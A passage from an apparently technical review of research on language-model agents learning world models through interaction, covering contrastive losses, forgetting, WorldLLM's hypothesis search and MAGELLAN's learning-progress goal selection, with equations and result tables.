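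Before training, the similarity between GPT-Neo's representations was 0.995 for different situations in the same wording, but only 0.55 for the same situation in different wordings. Training on one wording barely changed these values (0.994 and 0.54), and training on all four did not bring the representations of different wordings closer either.

This measure can miss important differences, though. The model with a similarity of 0.994 between rooms still completed 80% of its tasks, which it could not have done by treating all rooms alike. The differences that determine its commands must take up a small part of the vector, and training could change that part a great deal without moving the average.

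Aissi and colleagues also used the smallest Flan-T5 to estimate which parts of the prompt influenced the choice of command. After training, the goal had the most influence when the prompt used the familiar layout, but other parts had more influence when the layout changed. This shift helps explain why the model succeeded less often with unfamiliar layouts.

### Questions before and after training

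For the third test, Aissi and colleagues asked GPT-Neo some multiple-choice questions about which object goes with a household task. For washing clothes, the options were a highlighter, crackers, laundry detergent and a cupcake. For the other questions, GPT-Neo read a short story in which people move objects around and had to say how many objects ended up in a certain place.

Training GPT-Neo on one prompt raised its success in TWC-Medium from 0.18 to 0.80 with that prompt, but hardly improved its question answering. Its accuracy stayed at 49% on the object questions and rose from 9% to 13% on the counting questions.

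### A loss that pulls the wordings together

The proposed remedy adds a second term to the training objective. Let $z_i(s)$ be the model's internal vector for situation $s$ in wording $i$, let $s'$ be some other situation, and let $\Delta$ be the squared distance between two vectors. The contrastive loss for wordings $i$ and $j$ is

$$C_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(\Delta(z_i(s), z_j(s)) - \Delta(z_i(s), z_i(s')) + 1,\ 0\big)\Big].$$

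Suppose the vectors for two descriptions of the same room are 4 apart, while the vectors for two different rooms described in the same wording are only 1 apart. With a margin of 1, the loss is $4 - 1 + 1 = 4$. If training changes these distances to 0.5 and 2, the expression inside the maximum becomes negative and the loss is zero. To reach zero loss, the model has to place different situations at least 1 further apart than different descriptions of the same situation.

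The full objective adds this to PPO's loss, averaged over all pairs of the four prompts:

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \frac{\alpha}{16} \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5.$$

The agent still practises with only one prompt and sees the other three only in the comparisons. The results of all three tests for GPT-Neo in TWC-Medium are below, where the "new prompt" is a fifth version that no agent had seen.

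| Training | Success, mean of four prompts | Success, new prompt | Similarity across wordings | Object questions | Counting questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | – | 0.55 | 49% | 9% |
| One prompt | 0.72 | – | 0.54 | 49% | 13% |
| Four prompts | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 50% | 25% |
| One prompt, contrastive loss | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 63% | 52% |

The contrastive loss gave the best result in every column. In the two middle rows, using four prompts instead of one slightly lowered the average success rate but nearly doubled accuracy at counting, which shows that a model can get better at answering while getting slightly worse at acting.

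The remedy was less reliable in BabyAI-Text. The larger Flan-T5 averaged 0.82 with it and 0.85 with plain training on four prompts, and GPT-Neo still dropped to 0.60 on the prose version. Someone also has to write the alternative prompts by hand. GPT-Neo's vectors were still more similar for different situations in the same wording (0.994) than for the same situation in different wordings (0.94), so by this measure wording still affected the vectors more than content did.

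Aissi and colleagues take the better answers as a sign that the model understands its environment better. But the contrastive agent had the same kind of practice as the others, and the comparisons gave it no new information about what its actions do. The answer to a counting question is in the question's text, so a model can improve by getting better at extracting facts from text with an unfamiliar layout. The object questions require knowledge, but a model can get that kind of knowledge from reading. Neither set tests whether the model can predict what will happen after an action. Romac leaves open whether learning to control an environment helps a model predict its dynamics explicitly.

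### An earlier attempt: exercises from a simulated house

The question format came from a 2023 experiment, *Language Models Meet World Models*. Xiang, Tao and colleagues had other programs act in VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities, and turned the records into written exercises for language models. The language models learned from these exercises and never acted in the simulator themselves. The researchers call the simulator a world model, but it is the environment itself, not a model that predicts it.

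In the goal-directed half of the method, each goal was a list of conditions, such as a fork on the table and a plate on the table. A search program tried sequences of actions in the simulator, earning 2 points when it met a condition and losing 0.1 at every step. Two exercises used the resulting plans: writing a plan for an activity, and naming the activity from its plan.

The other half was random exploration, in which one or more simulated people took random actions while the simulator logged where every object went. Xiang and colleagues used the logs to make exercises in counting the objects at a location and listing the rooms an object had passed through.

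Training on such narrow material can make a model forget other things. To limit this, Xiang and colleagues combined two techniques. Elastic weight consolidation charges a penalty for changing weights that matter for ordinary text:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2.$$

Here $\theta_i^{*}$ is the original value of weight $i$, and $F_i$ is the average squared gradient of the original training loss with respect to that weight, so it is large where a small change would greatly increase that loss. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Forgetting was measured by perplexity on general text, which rises as a model predicts the text less well. For GPT-Neo, perplexity rose from 4.12 to 5.00 with the penalty alone, to 4.36 with LoRA alone and to 4.19 with both, so most of the protection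 came from LoRA.

The safeguards also affected what the models learned. Before this training, GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, correctly answered 78% of questions about which object suits a household task. Training without the safeguards reduced this to 51%, and training with them raised it to 85%.

The next table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-J and LLaMA-13B. Only the first two tests use types of exercise from training.

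| Test | GPT-J before | GPT-J after | LLaMA before | LLaMA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the objects in a place | 30 | 67 | 29 | 79 |
| List the rooms an object passed through | 34 | 99 | 39 | 97 |
| Pick the object that suits a task | 78 | 85 | 82 | 87 |
| Pick the object that does not | 35 | 40 | 43 | 30 |
| Name the activity from the final scene | 69 | 74 | 74 | 68 |
| Name the room before or after another | 30 | 35 | 29 | 79 |

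GPT-J and LLaMA both improved greatly on what they had practised. The share of GPT-J's plans that human judges thought would work also rose, from 24% before training to 62% afterwards. The gains were smaller on new kinds of question, and LLaMA got worse at two of them.

In the last row, GPT-J could list the rooms an apple had been in almost perfectly after training, but when asked where the apple was before the kitchen, it was right only about a third of the time, even though the answer is in that list. LLaMA did make this connection, so the failure is not inevitable, but a high score on one exercise doesn't guarantee that the model can use what it learned in another. Results on bAbI, an independent set of short reading puzzles, were similarly uneven. GPT-J's score rose from 35% to 85% on questions that ask for a list, but fell from 40% to 26% on questions that combine two facts.

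Aissi and colleagues describe their questions as based on TWC-Medium, but they may have reused a 194-question counting test from Xiang and colleagues. Their four counting scores correspond exactly to 17, 26, 49 and 100 correct answers out of 194. If they did reuse that test, GPT-Neo's gain was on stories from a different simulated house, which would make the improvement more general but less informative about what the model had learned in its own environment.

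### Physical and common-sense questions from outside

In *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, a language model chose its own actions in VirtualHome. One task was to enjoy snacks in front of the television. The agent could not switch on the television while holding chips in one hand and milk in the other, so it had to learn to put one of them down first. An agent trained only on heating a pancake completed the snack task 97% of the time, while the untrained model almost never did.

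The same paper tested the trained models on standard question sets and found that scores changed little. On PIQA, which asks about everyday physical common sense, accuracy was 0.79 before and after training. Scores on two other sets of common-sense and science questions rose by at most 0.01, and the score on a test of general knowledge fell from 0.33 to 0.32 or 0.30, depending on the training task. PIQA isn't designed to test what the agent learned about full hands in VirtualHome, so the result rules out a broad gain in physical knowledge but not a narrower one.

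*Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images, on pictures of block towers with the top block out of line. The model replied with a distance to move the block. One version learned by reinforcement learning, from a score for the resulting tower, and another learned by imitation, from examples of the best move. After training, both scored about 20 points out of 20.

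The next test was to predict whether such a tower would stand, which depends on the same quantity, the top block's distance from the centre. The model trained by reinforcement was right 79% of the time and the one trained by imitation 62%, where guessing gives 50%. Training directly on the question gave 94% and 97%. On photographs of real wooden towers, the two models trained to move blocks scored only 57% and 53%. They also failed to move the loose block correctly when it started on the floor beside the tower, although the task still required only a sideways move.

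Schulze Buschoff and colleagues find no reliable advantage for either interaction or imitation. The gap between 79% and 62% favors interaction, but with a 32-billion-parameter model, the imitator's training transferred somewhat and the reinforcement-trained version's did not. Even before any training, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activations to tell stable towers from unstable ones, but practice at moving blocks did not teach the model to use that information to judge stability.

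This experiment involved little interaction. The model made one move, got a score and never saw the tower it had built. In a longer version, it saw the results of two moves but had not chosen them. An agent that pushes a block too far, watches the tower fall and tries again might learn more.

Agents that see the results of all their actions also have trouble outside their training environments. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* reports weaker transfer to unseen environments. The drop correlates with changes in both the background knowledge an environment requires and the form of its observations and commands. Similarly, a change of layout alone hurt the agents in TWC-Medium.

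### Forgetting

*SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that Google built by training a Gemini model to play three-dimensional video games. Before this training, two Gemini models could discuss games fluently and answer science questions, but they completed only 3.2% and 7.0% of the game tasks, even with carefully refined prompts.

Training weakened some of the agent's other abilities. After it learned from recorded human play, its scores were lower than the original model's by 4% in programming, 16% in science and 26% in mathematics. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the losses were 8%, 20% and 15%, so most of the damage had appeared before that stage. *SIMA 2* describes the regression as minor, which seems to understate a 20% loss in science.

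That fits a more general comparison in *RL's Razor* (2025), which tested a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on three language tasks, including chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and also trained a simulated robot. Supervised training consistently improved performance on the new task but caused substantial forgetting, while reinforcement learning caused less. The model forgot more when training moved its output probabilities further from the original ones. Similarly, when Schulze Buschoff and colleagues taught an older Qwen model two block tasks in succession, reinforcement learning preserved the first task, but supervised training soon damaged it.

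### Can an agent act well without predicting?

The block-moving models placed blocks almost perfectly but often misjudged whether a tower would stand, so a model's actions can improve much more than its predictions. Conversely, the small models of Li and colleagues learned to predict ALFWorld's responses without being trained to complete any task there. WorldLLM likewise aims to improve a language model's predictions rather than its choice of actions. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* treats prediction as a separate skill, to be trained before the model is rewarded for finishing tasks.

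A theoretical result in *General agents contain world models* (2025) seems to suggest the opposite. The paper proves that an agent that can reach a sufficiently wide range of goals must have learned its environment's dynamics, in the sense that an observer could reconstruct them from its policy. For example, if an agent reliably picks the easier of two goals, an observer can tell from its choice which outcome is more likely, and can work out the probabilities from enough such choices.

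The proof doesn't contradict the experiments, because it concerns agents far more versatile than these. An agent with only a few types of task, like GLAM's, can get by on rules such as "turn towards the ball". The theorem also applies only to an agent's choices. The dynamics might be recoverable from those choices even if the same model gives a wrong answer when asked in words what will happen. Practice on more varied goals should therefore improve a model's predictions, but researchers still have to test them directly.

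None of these experiments isolates the effect of curiosity. The acting agents learned from rewards for completing tasks, in some cases after imitation. Xiang and colleagues used random exploration and did not compare it with a more selective way of gathering experience. An experiment could isolate the effect by giving two copies of a model the same number of steps in the same environment, letting a curiosity signal guide only one of them, and then giving both the same prediction tests and questions.

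## WorldLLM: rewarding an agent for finding what the model predicts badly

Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *WorldLLM*. They sent several kinds of explorer into the same text game, used what each one found to improve a language model's predictions, and then gave every version of the model the same test. Some explorers received a curiosity reward, one acted at random, and others followed a script. The game had no tasks and gave no extrinsic reward. Romac, who helped supervise the project, describes it as a follow-up to GLAM, meant to find out whether acting in an environment could also make a model better at predicting it.

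WorldLLM leaves the language model's weights alone. What it changes is a list of hypotheses, written in English, that goes into the model's prompt. The world model is then

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, H),$$

where $H$ is the list, and learning means finding a better $H$. Levy and colleagues preferred this to fine-tuning because it costs less, should need less data and leaves a result that people can read.

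### A predictor, a proposer and an explorer

The predictor, called the Statistician, is a language model that takes the hypotheses, the current state and the action as input. The system computes the log-probability that the model assigns to the sentence the game returned, much as GLAM scores commands, so the model doesn't have to generate an answer. A value near zero means the model gave the sentence a probability close to 1.

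The proposer, or Scientist, is the same model with a different prompt. The prompt contains recent experience, the current hypotheses and the episodes those hypotheses predicted worst. The model's task is to write concise rules that would predict the game better.

The explorer, or Experimenter, chooses the actions, so the language model never acts. In the curiosity experiments, the Experimenter is a small separate network with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained with PPO. It receives a description of the room in symbols instead of sentences. Levy and colleagues note that it would be natural to use the language model as the policy too, as GLAM does, but they kept the simpler arrangement to concentrate on prediction.

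The design borrows from a view in developmental psychology that children form intuitive theories of the world and revise them as evidence comes in. It also builds on a 2024 system by Piriyakulkij and colleagues, in which a language model proposes rules and the agent computes the exact information gain of every possible experiment. That calculation is infeasible in most environments, so WorldLLM trains an explorer on simpler rewards. Piriyakulkij and colleagues wanted correct theories in a format that a program could test directly, whereas WorldLLM keeps whatever text makes the predictor give a higher probability to what happened, even if it doesn't state a true rule.

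### Growing carrots and cows

The game, Playground-Text, puts the agent in a room with water, seeds and baby animals. Water turns a seed into a grown plant. A small herbivore (a pig, cow or sheep) needs one grown plant to grow up, and a big herbivore (an elephant, giraffe or rhinoceros) needs two. The agent can go to an object, pick up what it is standing on, and release a held object onto another one. It can carry two things at once. After each command the game returns one sentence about what changed, such as "The objects transform into the potato."

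The six types of transition are walking to an object, holding one object, holding two objects, growing a plant, growing a small herbivore and growing a big herbivore. Of the 168 transitions in the test set, 120 are walks and only nine show an animal growing.

Two features of the game make it easier to predict. The predictor's prompt already lists the kinds of object and explains that releasing one on another can transform it. The game also forbids any release that would have no effect, so the agent never sees a failed experiment, such as pouring water on a baby cow and finding that nothing happens.

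### One iteration in numbers

Phi-3-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, filled both language-model roles, with its weights compressed to four bits each. Each explorer was run eight times with different random seeds, for 400 iterations per run.

Each iteration begins with 150 transitions from the explorer. The predictor scores the current list of hypotheses on them, the proposer writes a new list, and the predictor scores that too. The system keeps one of the two lists and repeats the step until it has evaluated five candidates.

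The table shows this with three transitions and invented log-probabilities.

| What happened | Current list | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the water: standing on the water | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Pick it up: holding the water | −1.0 | −1.1 | −1.2 |
| Release it on the carrot seed: a carrot | −6.0 | −2.0 | −3.4 |
| Score (sum) | −7.5 | −4.0 | −5.2 |

To choose between the current list $H$ and a candidate $H'$, the system uses the Metropolis rule. It draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and accepts the candidate if

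$$\log u < S(H') - S(H),$$

where $S$ is the score. Candidate A improves the score by 3.5. Since $\log u$ is never positive, the system is certain to accept it. A does slightly worse on the first two transitions, but it raises the probability of the carrot sentence from about 0.2% to 14%.

The proposer then writes candidate B, which scores 1.2 below A. The chance of accepting it is $e^{-1.2}$, or about 30%. If $u$ is 0.62, its logarithm is −0.48, which is above −1.2, so A stays. If $u$ is 0.2, its logarithm is −1.61, which is below −1.2, so B replaces A although it is worse. Occasionally accepting a worse list helps the search move past a list that no small edit can improve.

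The rule comes from Bayesian statistics. If all lists are equally plausible beforehand, a list's probability given the evidence is proportional to the probability that it gives to the evidence. A Metropolis search visits lists in that proportion only if the evidence stays the same and the proposer is as likely to go from list A to list B as from B to A. WorldLLM replaces the evidence at every iteration, and its proposer is a language model, which may not meet the second condition, so in practice the procedure is a search for text that scores well.

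With 150 transitions, it is also nearly greedy. A candidate that lowers the log-probability by an average of only 0.05 per transition lowers the total by 7.5, so the system would accept it about once in 1,800 tries.

At the end of the iteration, PPO updates the explorer. The reward is the prediction error under the current list, candidate A, so growing the carrot now earns 2.0 and walking to the water earns 0.9. The explorer learns to grow things because the current hypotheses predict those outcomes worst.

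### Three rewards against random and scripted exploration

Another version of the explorer works for absolute learning progress, the size of the change in log-probability between one iteration's list and the next:

$$r = \big|\log P(s' \mid s, a, H_{t-1}) - \log P(s' \mid s, a, H_t)\big|.$$

In the example, where A replaced the old list, the reward is 4.0 for the carrot, 0.4 for the walk and 0.1 for the pick-up. A third version averages this progress within each of the six transition types and carries over part of the average from earlier iterations. The researchers supplied the six types, so this explorer starts with information about the game that the other two lack.

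For comparison, Levy and colleagues programmed four explorers that do not learn. One acts at random. An "ideal" explorer gathers the same mix of transitions as the test set, and a "hardest" one always grows animals. The "curriculum" explorer grows plants for the first third of the run, then small herbivores, then both kinds of animal.

The main measure is how much the hypotheses improved the log-probability of the test transitions, averaged over the whole run:

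$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\log P(D_{\text{test}} \mid H_t)}{\log P(D_{\text{test}} \mid \emptyset)}.$$

The denominator is the result without hypotheses. A score of 0 means the hypotheses did not help, 1 means the model was always fully confident in the right sentence, and a negative score means the hypotheses made its predictions worse.

| Explorer | Walk | Hold one | Hold two | Grow plant | Grow small herbivore | Grow big herbivore |
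|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Ideal | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Curriculum | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Hardest | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Prediction error | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Learning progress by type | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Learning progress | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.17 | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

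Prediction error gave the best results of the three curiosity rewards on everything except walking. For growing a plant it scored 0.62, against 0.34 for random exploration and 0.81 for the ideal explorer. Its lead over random exploration is about three times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The explorer also learned to grow plants and both kinds of animal without any reward for growing them.

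The results for learning progress by type are weaker than Levy and colleagues suggest. They say it performs significantly better than random exploration, but for plants it scored 0.42 and random exploration scored 0.34, and each score varied by about 0.25 between runs. Eight runs are too few to establish such a small difference.

The comparison between curiosity and random exploration was fair in that the proposer received 150 transitions per iteration from every explorer. But an explorer with a curiosity reward took 3,600 steps per iteration to train its own network and passed on only the last 150 transitions. Over a full run, it took 1.44 million steps in the game, while the random explorer took 60,000. The experiment shows that curiosity selected more useful evidence, but not that it made better use of the same amount of experience. A random explorer that took 3,600 steps per iteration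 and kept the 150 worst-predicted transitions would have been a stricter baseline.

### Why learning progress failed

In WorldLLM, rewarding plain learning progress produced hypotheses that described little besides walking, even though it should be the safer reward because it avoids the noisy-TV problem. For growing plants, the model's predictions were slightly worse with these hypotheses than with none.

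This happens because WorldLLM's predictor changes only when the system accepts a new list, whereas in the usual setting for learning progress, a model improves a little with each observation. If the system rejects all five candidates in an iteration, the probabilities before and after are identical, so learning progress gives every transition a reward of zero. Prediction error would still give the carrot in the example above a reward of 2.0.

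The system accepted around 20% of candidates at the start of a run, but the rate eventually fell to 2% as better lists became harder to find. At 2% per candidate, about nine iterations in ten change nothing. In one run that Levy and colleagues plotted, most of the explorer's rewards were zero. The few high ones came early, while the predictor was still learning the sentences about walking. After that, the rewards no longer favoured any action over another, and Levy and colleagues report that the explorer drifted towards random behaviour.

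That can't be the whole explanation, because the explorer that acted at random throughout scored 0.34 on plants, well above −0.07. The early rewards may also have hurt later performance. They trained the explorer to walk around, the proposer wrote a list that suited walking, and the nearly greedy search then had trouble moving away from that list.

Averaging by type helps because the reward outlasts the iteration that produced it. Let $m$ be the remembered progress for a type of transition. After each iteration the system updates it to

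$$m \leftarrow \alpha m + (1-\alpha)\,\bar{r},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average new progress for that type. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the value Levy and colleagues chose after some trials, a burst of progress loses half its effect in about seven iterations. With $\alpha = 0.6$ it does so in less than two.

When $\alpha$ was below 0.9, the explorer moved in cycles. Its reward ran out before the proposer had found a better list, it went back to acting at random, and the hypotheses returned to an earlier stage. As $\alpha$ gets closer to 1, the explorer keeps collecting rewards for progress that ended long ago. The researchers suggest adding a little prediction error to the reward so that it never disappears.

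The failure therefore comes more from a poor estimate of learning progress than from a flaw in the idea. Amayuelas and colleagues, who use WorldLLM as an example of curiosity without weight changes, also attribute the failure to estimation. Progress may be easier to measure by an agent's success at goals, as MAGELLAN does.

### Why prediction error suited this game

The way the game describes events helped prediction error work as a reward. Predicting a walk to an elephant involves one object, while predicting that a baby elephant grows involves three, the elephant and the two plants that the agent releases on it. The more advanced transitions were therefore harder for a language model to predict from the start, so rewarding bad predictions led the explorer to them. Levy and colleagues do not expect this pattern to hold so neatly in more complex environments, and they warn that the reward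 may work less well there.

The game is also deterministic, which affects how well prediction error works as a reward. *Curiosity-Critic* derives an ideal reward, which is the current error minus the error that would remain once the model had learned all it could. In a deterministic world, a good enough model ends with no error, so prediction error equals the ideal reward. This doesn't hold in the half-random grid that *Curiosity-Critic* uses. There, learning progress beat prediction error, the reverse of their order in WorldLLM, and random exploration beat both, with an average error of 2.35.

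Even in a deterministic game, some error can remain because the learner is limited. WorldLLM's predictor can improve only through a short text in its prompt. If the proposer never finds text that helps predict some transition, the explorer will keep earning a reward for it, just as it would in front of a noisy television. Something like this may have happened with the animals.

### Better probabilities, mixed predictions

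Hypotheses can raise the probability of the right sentence without making it more likely than the wrong ones. Suppose they raise its log-probability from −12 to −4, and that of each of three wrong sentences from −10 to −3. The error falls by two thirds, but the right sentence still ranks fourth.

Levy and colleagues therefore also had the predictor generate the next sentence. They allowed only sentences that the game could validly return from the current state, and counted a prediction as successful if the correct sentence was among the model's top three. The table gives the success rates at the end of training.

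| Explorer | Walk | Hold one | Hold two | Grow plant | Grow small herbivore | Grow big herbivore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hypotheses | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Ideal | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Curriculum | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Prediction error | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
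| Learning progress by type | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learning progress | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The clearest success is growing a plant. Without hypotheses, Phi-3-mini never had the right answer in its top three. It had it 74% of the time after exploration rewarded for prediction error, but only 18% after random exploration. Across the whole test set, which is mostly walks, accuracy weighted by the number of cases is about 70% without hypotheses, 79% with random exploration, 87% with prediction error and 91% with the ideal explorer.

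The clearest failure is on small herbivores. The success rate of 0.02 matches one right answer in 48, from six test cases in each of eight runs. The same hypotheses scored 0.61 on the likelihood measure for this type. They made the right sentence much more probable, but almost never probable enough to reach the top three. The success rate for big herbivores, 0.29, is based on only three cases per run and varied greatly between runs.

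The curriculum explorer did best on both kinds of animal, even though its likelihood scores were lower than the ideal explorer's. It encountered the game's rules one at a time, in order of difficulty. The proposer also kept finding acceptable new lists for longer with this explorer than with the other scripted ones, so the order of the evidence seems to matter as well as the mix.

The hypotheses also made some predictions worse. When the agent picks up a single object, the model had the right sentence in its top three every time without hypotheses, but only 67% of the time with hypotheses from runs where the agent explored for prediction error. A published list from one of these runs points to a possible reason. It gives two results for the same pick-up command. In one entry the agent then holds the water, and in two others it holds "the water and the water". The correct result depends on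 what the agent was already carrying, which the list leaves out. Accuracy on holding two objects rose from 0 to 34% in these runs, so the model may have been choosing between two memorised sentences without a rule for when each applies.

### Written hypotheses against fine-tuning

Levy and colleagues then fine-tuned Phi-3-mini on the transitions that the prediction-error explorer had collected, using ordinary next-word training to predict the game's response from the state and action. The fine-tuned model ranked the right sentence in its top three for every test case of all six types.

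So the explorer had found enough evidence to predict the whole game, including the small herbivores. WorldLLM fell short either in turning that evidence into hypotheses or in using the hypotheses to make predictions. The two methods also changed the probabilities differently. In a case where a plant grows, the written hypotheses made all the possible outcomes more probable, though the right one remained the most probable, whereas fine-tuning made the right outcome more probable and the others much less probable.

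The researchers expected written theories to have an advantage when the environment changed, because a rule such as "water makes seeds grow" should still work after a change of wording, more so than weights adjusted to particular sentences. They tested this by rewording the game's responses without changing its rules. "You are standing on the water" became "The water is beneath you", and a carrot now "results from combining the objects". The table gives top-three accuracy in the reworded game without further learning.

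| Model | Walk | Hold one | Hold two | Grow plant | Grow small herbivore | Grow big herbivore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hypotheses | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hypotheses, prediction error | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.67 |

The written hypotheses scored zero on every growing task, no matter which explorer had gathered the evidence, including the ideal one and the curriculum. The fine-tuned model kept part of what it had learned. It was right in a fifth of the cases with small herbivores and two thirds of those with big ones, though again there were only three big-herbivore cases per run. Both methods did worse than the original model at predicting what happens when the agent picks up one object.

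Neither result shows good generalisation. In the reworded game, the fine-tuned model gave very low probabilities to all the candidate outcomes, and the right one was only slightly more probable than the others in the case that Levy and colleagues examined. Even so, the test was a fair one of written theories' supposed strength, and they did not show it.

### Did the hypotheses capture the rules?

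The hypotheses show what went wrong. The published list from a prediction-error run reads like a log of one episode, in which the agent goes to the water, picks it up, goes to a berry seed and gives it the water. The list records the game's exact response to each action but contains no statement about seeds in general. The list from the ideal explorer has the same form, with entries for turning a beet seed into a beet and feeding the beet to a baby cow.

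Such a list helps the predictor as examples in a prompt usually do, by supplying the game's phrases, so the model can copy a phrase and change the noun. Examples helped frontier models in ALFWorld in much the same way. Once the phrases change, the examples show sentences that the game no longer uses. Levy and colleagues give this explanation.

Writing the list as a log of the episode may also explain the trouble with animals. Both lists break off mid-sentence, apparently because the model ran out of space. An episode starts with fetching water and growing plants, so the list can end before any animal has eaten. The list from the prediction-error run stops at the second plant. The ideal explorer's list mentions the cow just before the end, and the ideal explorer did better on small herbivores. This pattern fits the results, but two lists are weak evidence.

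A few changes might lead to better proposals. The system was supposed to look for the smallest list of hypotheses that predicts well, but the version that ran rewarded only good prediction, so one rule scored no higher than ten examples that predicted equally well. A preference for short lists would be easy to add to the Bayesian score. The system also judged each list on only the latest 150 transitions, so it could drop a correct rule about plants without penalty while the explorer was interacting with animals. Storing older transitions would prevent that. Evolving several lists in parallel would make a run less likely to get stuck. In preliminary trials with a larger model, Phi-4, as the proposer, the system accepted more of the candidates.

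The results don't show how much of the failure is due to the predictor. Phi-3-mini could not recognise the same event in the new wording, though a person who had read that giving water to a berry seed yields a berry probably could. It might have failed even with a perfect list of rules. Putting the true rules in the prompt by hand would have settled this and shown the best score that any proposer could reach with this predictor.

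The curriculum explorer's runs did produce rules closer to a theory. The published list uses general conditions, grouping seeds with "gentle creature" and naming bears, mice and wolves, none of which exist in the game. It also includes a false rule that an animal given water will transform, when animals in Playground-Text actually grow by eating plants. The rule survived because no explorer could have collected a transition that contradicted it, since the game forbids releasing water on an animal.

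## MAGELLAN: choosing goals by learning progress

Curiosity can also decide which goal an agent practises. An agent with thousands of possible goals can't practise them all, and many will be too easy, too hard or impossible. MAGELLAN trains a language model to estimate which goals the agent's success rate is changing on, and the agent practises those. It computes learning progress from how often the agent reaches its goals, whereas WorldLLM computed it from how well the model predicted single transitions. The agent learns with SAC-GLAM, a successor to GLAM from the same research group.

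### Learning from old and failed attempts

GLAM uses PPO, an on-policy algorithm, so each update uses experience from the current version of the policy and then discards it. This wastes data when most attempts fail, as they often do when an agent picks its own goals. *SAC-GLAM* (Gaven, Romac and colleagues, 2024) replaces PPO with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that can also learn from actions chosen by earlier versions of the policy. The agent stores its transitions in a replay buffer and draws a batch from it for every update, so one transition can contribute to many updates.

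The language model still scores the allowed commands as in GLAM. A second component, the critic, estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each command, which is the return the agent can expect if it issues $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. Leaving out a bonus for varied behaviour, the critic learns to match the target

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \gamma^3\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[Q(s_{t+3}, a)\big],$$

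which adds three recorded rewards to the critic's own estimate of what follows. Training then makes commands with a high $Q$ more probable. An untrained critic would give the pretrained model bad advice, so for a short warm-up period only the critic learns.

Off-policy learning also permits hindsight relabelling, in which a failed attempt counts as a success at whatever the agent did achieve. In the experiments, if the agent was told to grow a rose but only picked up the water, a simulated partner described this as "grasp the water". The agent stored the episode as a failure at growing the rose and the relevant part of it as a success at grasping the water. PPO can't properly use the second record, because the policy chose the commands in it when prompted with a different goal.

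Gaven and colleagues tested this in a version of Playground-Text with 8,470 tasks, 98% of which require doing two things in a set order. They trained a Flan-T5 model with about 250 million parameters for 400,000 steps, four times with each method. SAC-GLAM learned more per step than the PPO version but took longer to run. Relabelling further improved learning per step and made the total training time about equal to PPO's. Relabelling was easy in this game because the partner's descriptions were always available. In an environment without such descriptions, something else would have to judge what the agent had achieved.

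Relabelling makes failures useful, but it doesn't determine what the agent should try next. Romac reports that early experiments with random goals quickly ran into limits, which led the group to MAGELLAN.

### Estimating progress on thousands of goals

Ideally, an agent would choose goals by future progress. If $P_t(g)$ is its probability of reaching goal $g$ after $t$ episodes, the progress from $k$ more episodes of practice on $g$ is

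$$LP^k_t(g) = P_{t+k}(g) - P_t(g).$$

No one can measure future progress on a goal in advance, so most methods assume that recent progress will continue. Even recent progress is hard to measure for thousands of goals. With 25,000 goals, testing each one once per 1,000 training episodes would take 25 test episodes for every training episode. Using only the results of training requires no extra episodes, but 500,000 training episodes spread evenly over those goals give each one just 20 attempts. Experts can group similar goals if they know in advance which ones belong together.

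Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, trained a predictor that generalises from one goal to another. It reads the agent's prompt, which contains the instruction and the objects in the room. A small network on top of the language model then outputs $C_\theta(g)$, the predicted probability that the agent will succeed. Every finished episode supplies an outcome $r$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and training minimises the binary cross-entropy

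$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,r \log C_\theta(g) + (1-r)\log(1 - C_\theta(g))\,\big]$$

over the latest 5,000 episodes, drawing recent ones more often. If the predictor gives a goal a probability of 0.57, the loss is 0.56 when the agent succeeds and 0.84 when it fails. Each update also changes the predictions for similar goals. A success at growing a carrot can raise the estimate for growing a tomato, even if the agent has never tried that.

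The system keeps the last 100 versions of the predictor's weights and compares the newest with the oldest:

$$ALP_t(g) = \big|\,C_{\theta_t}(g) - C_{\theta_{t-N}}(g)\,\big|.$$

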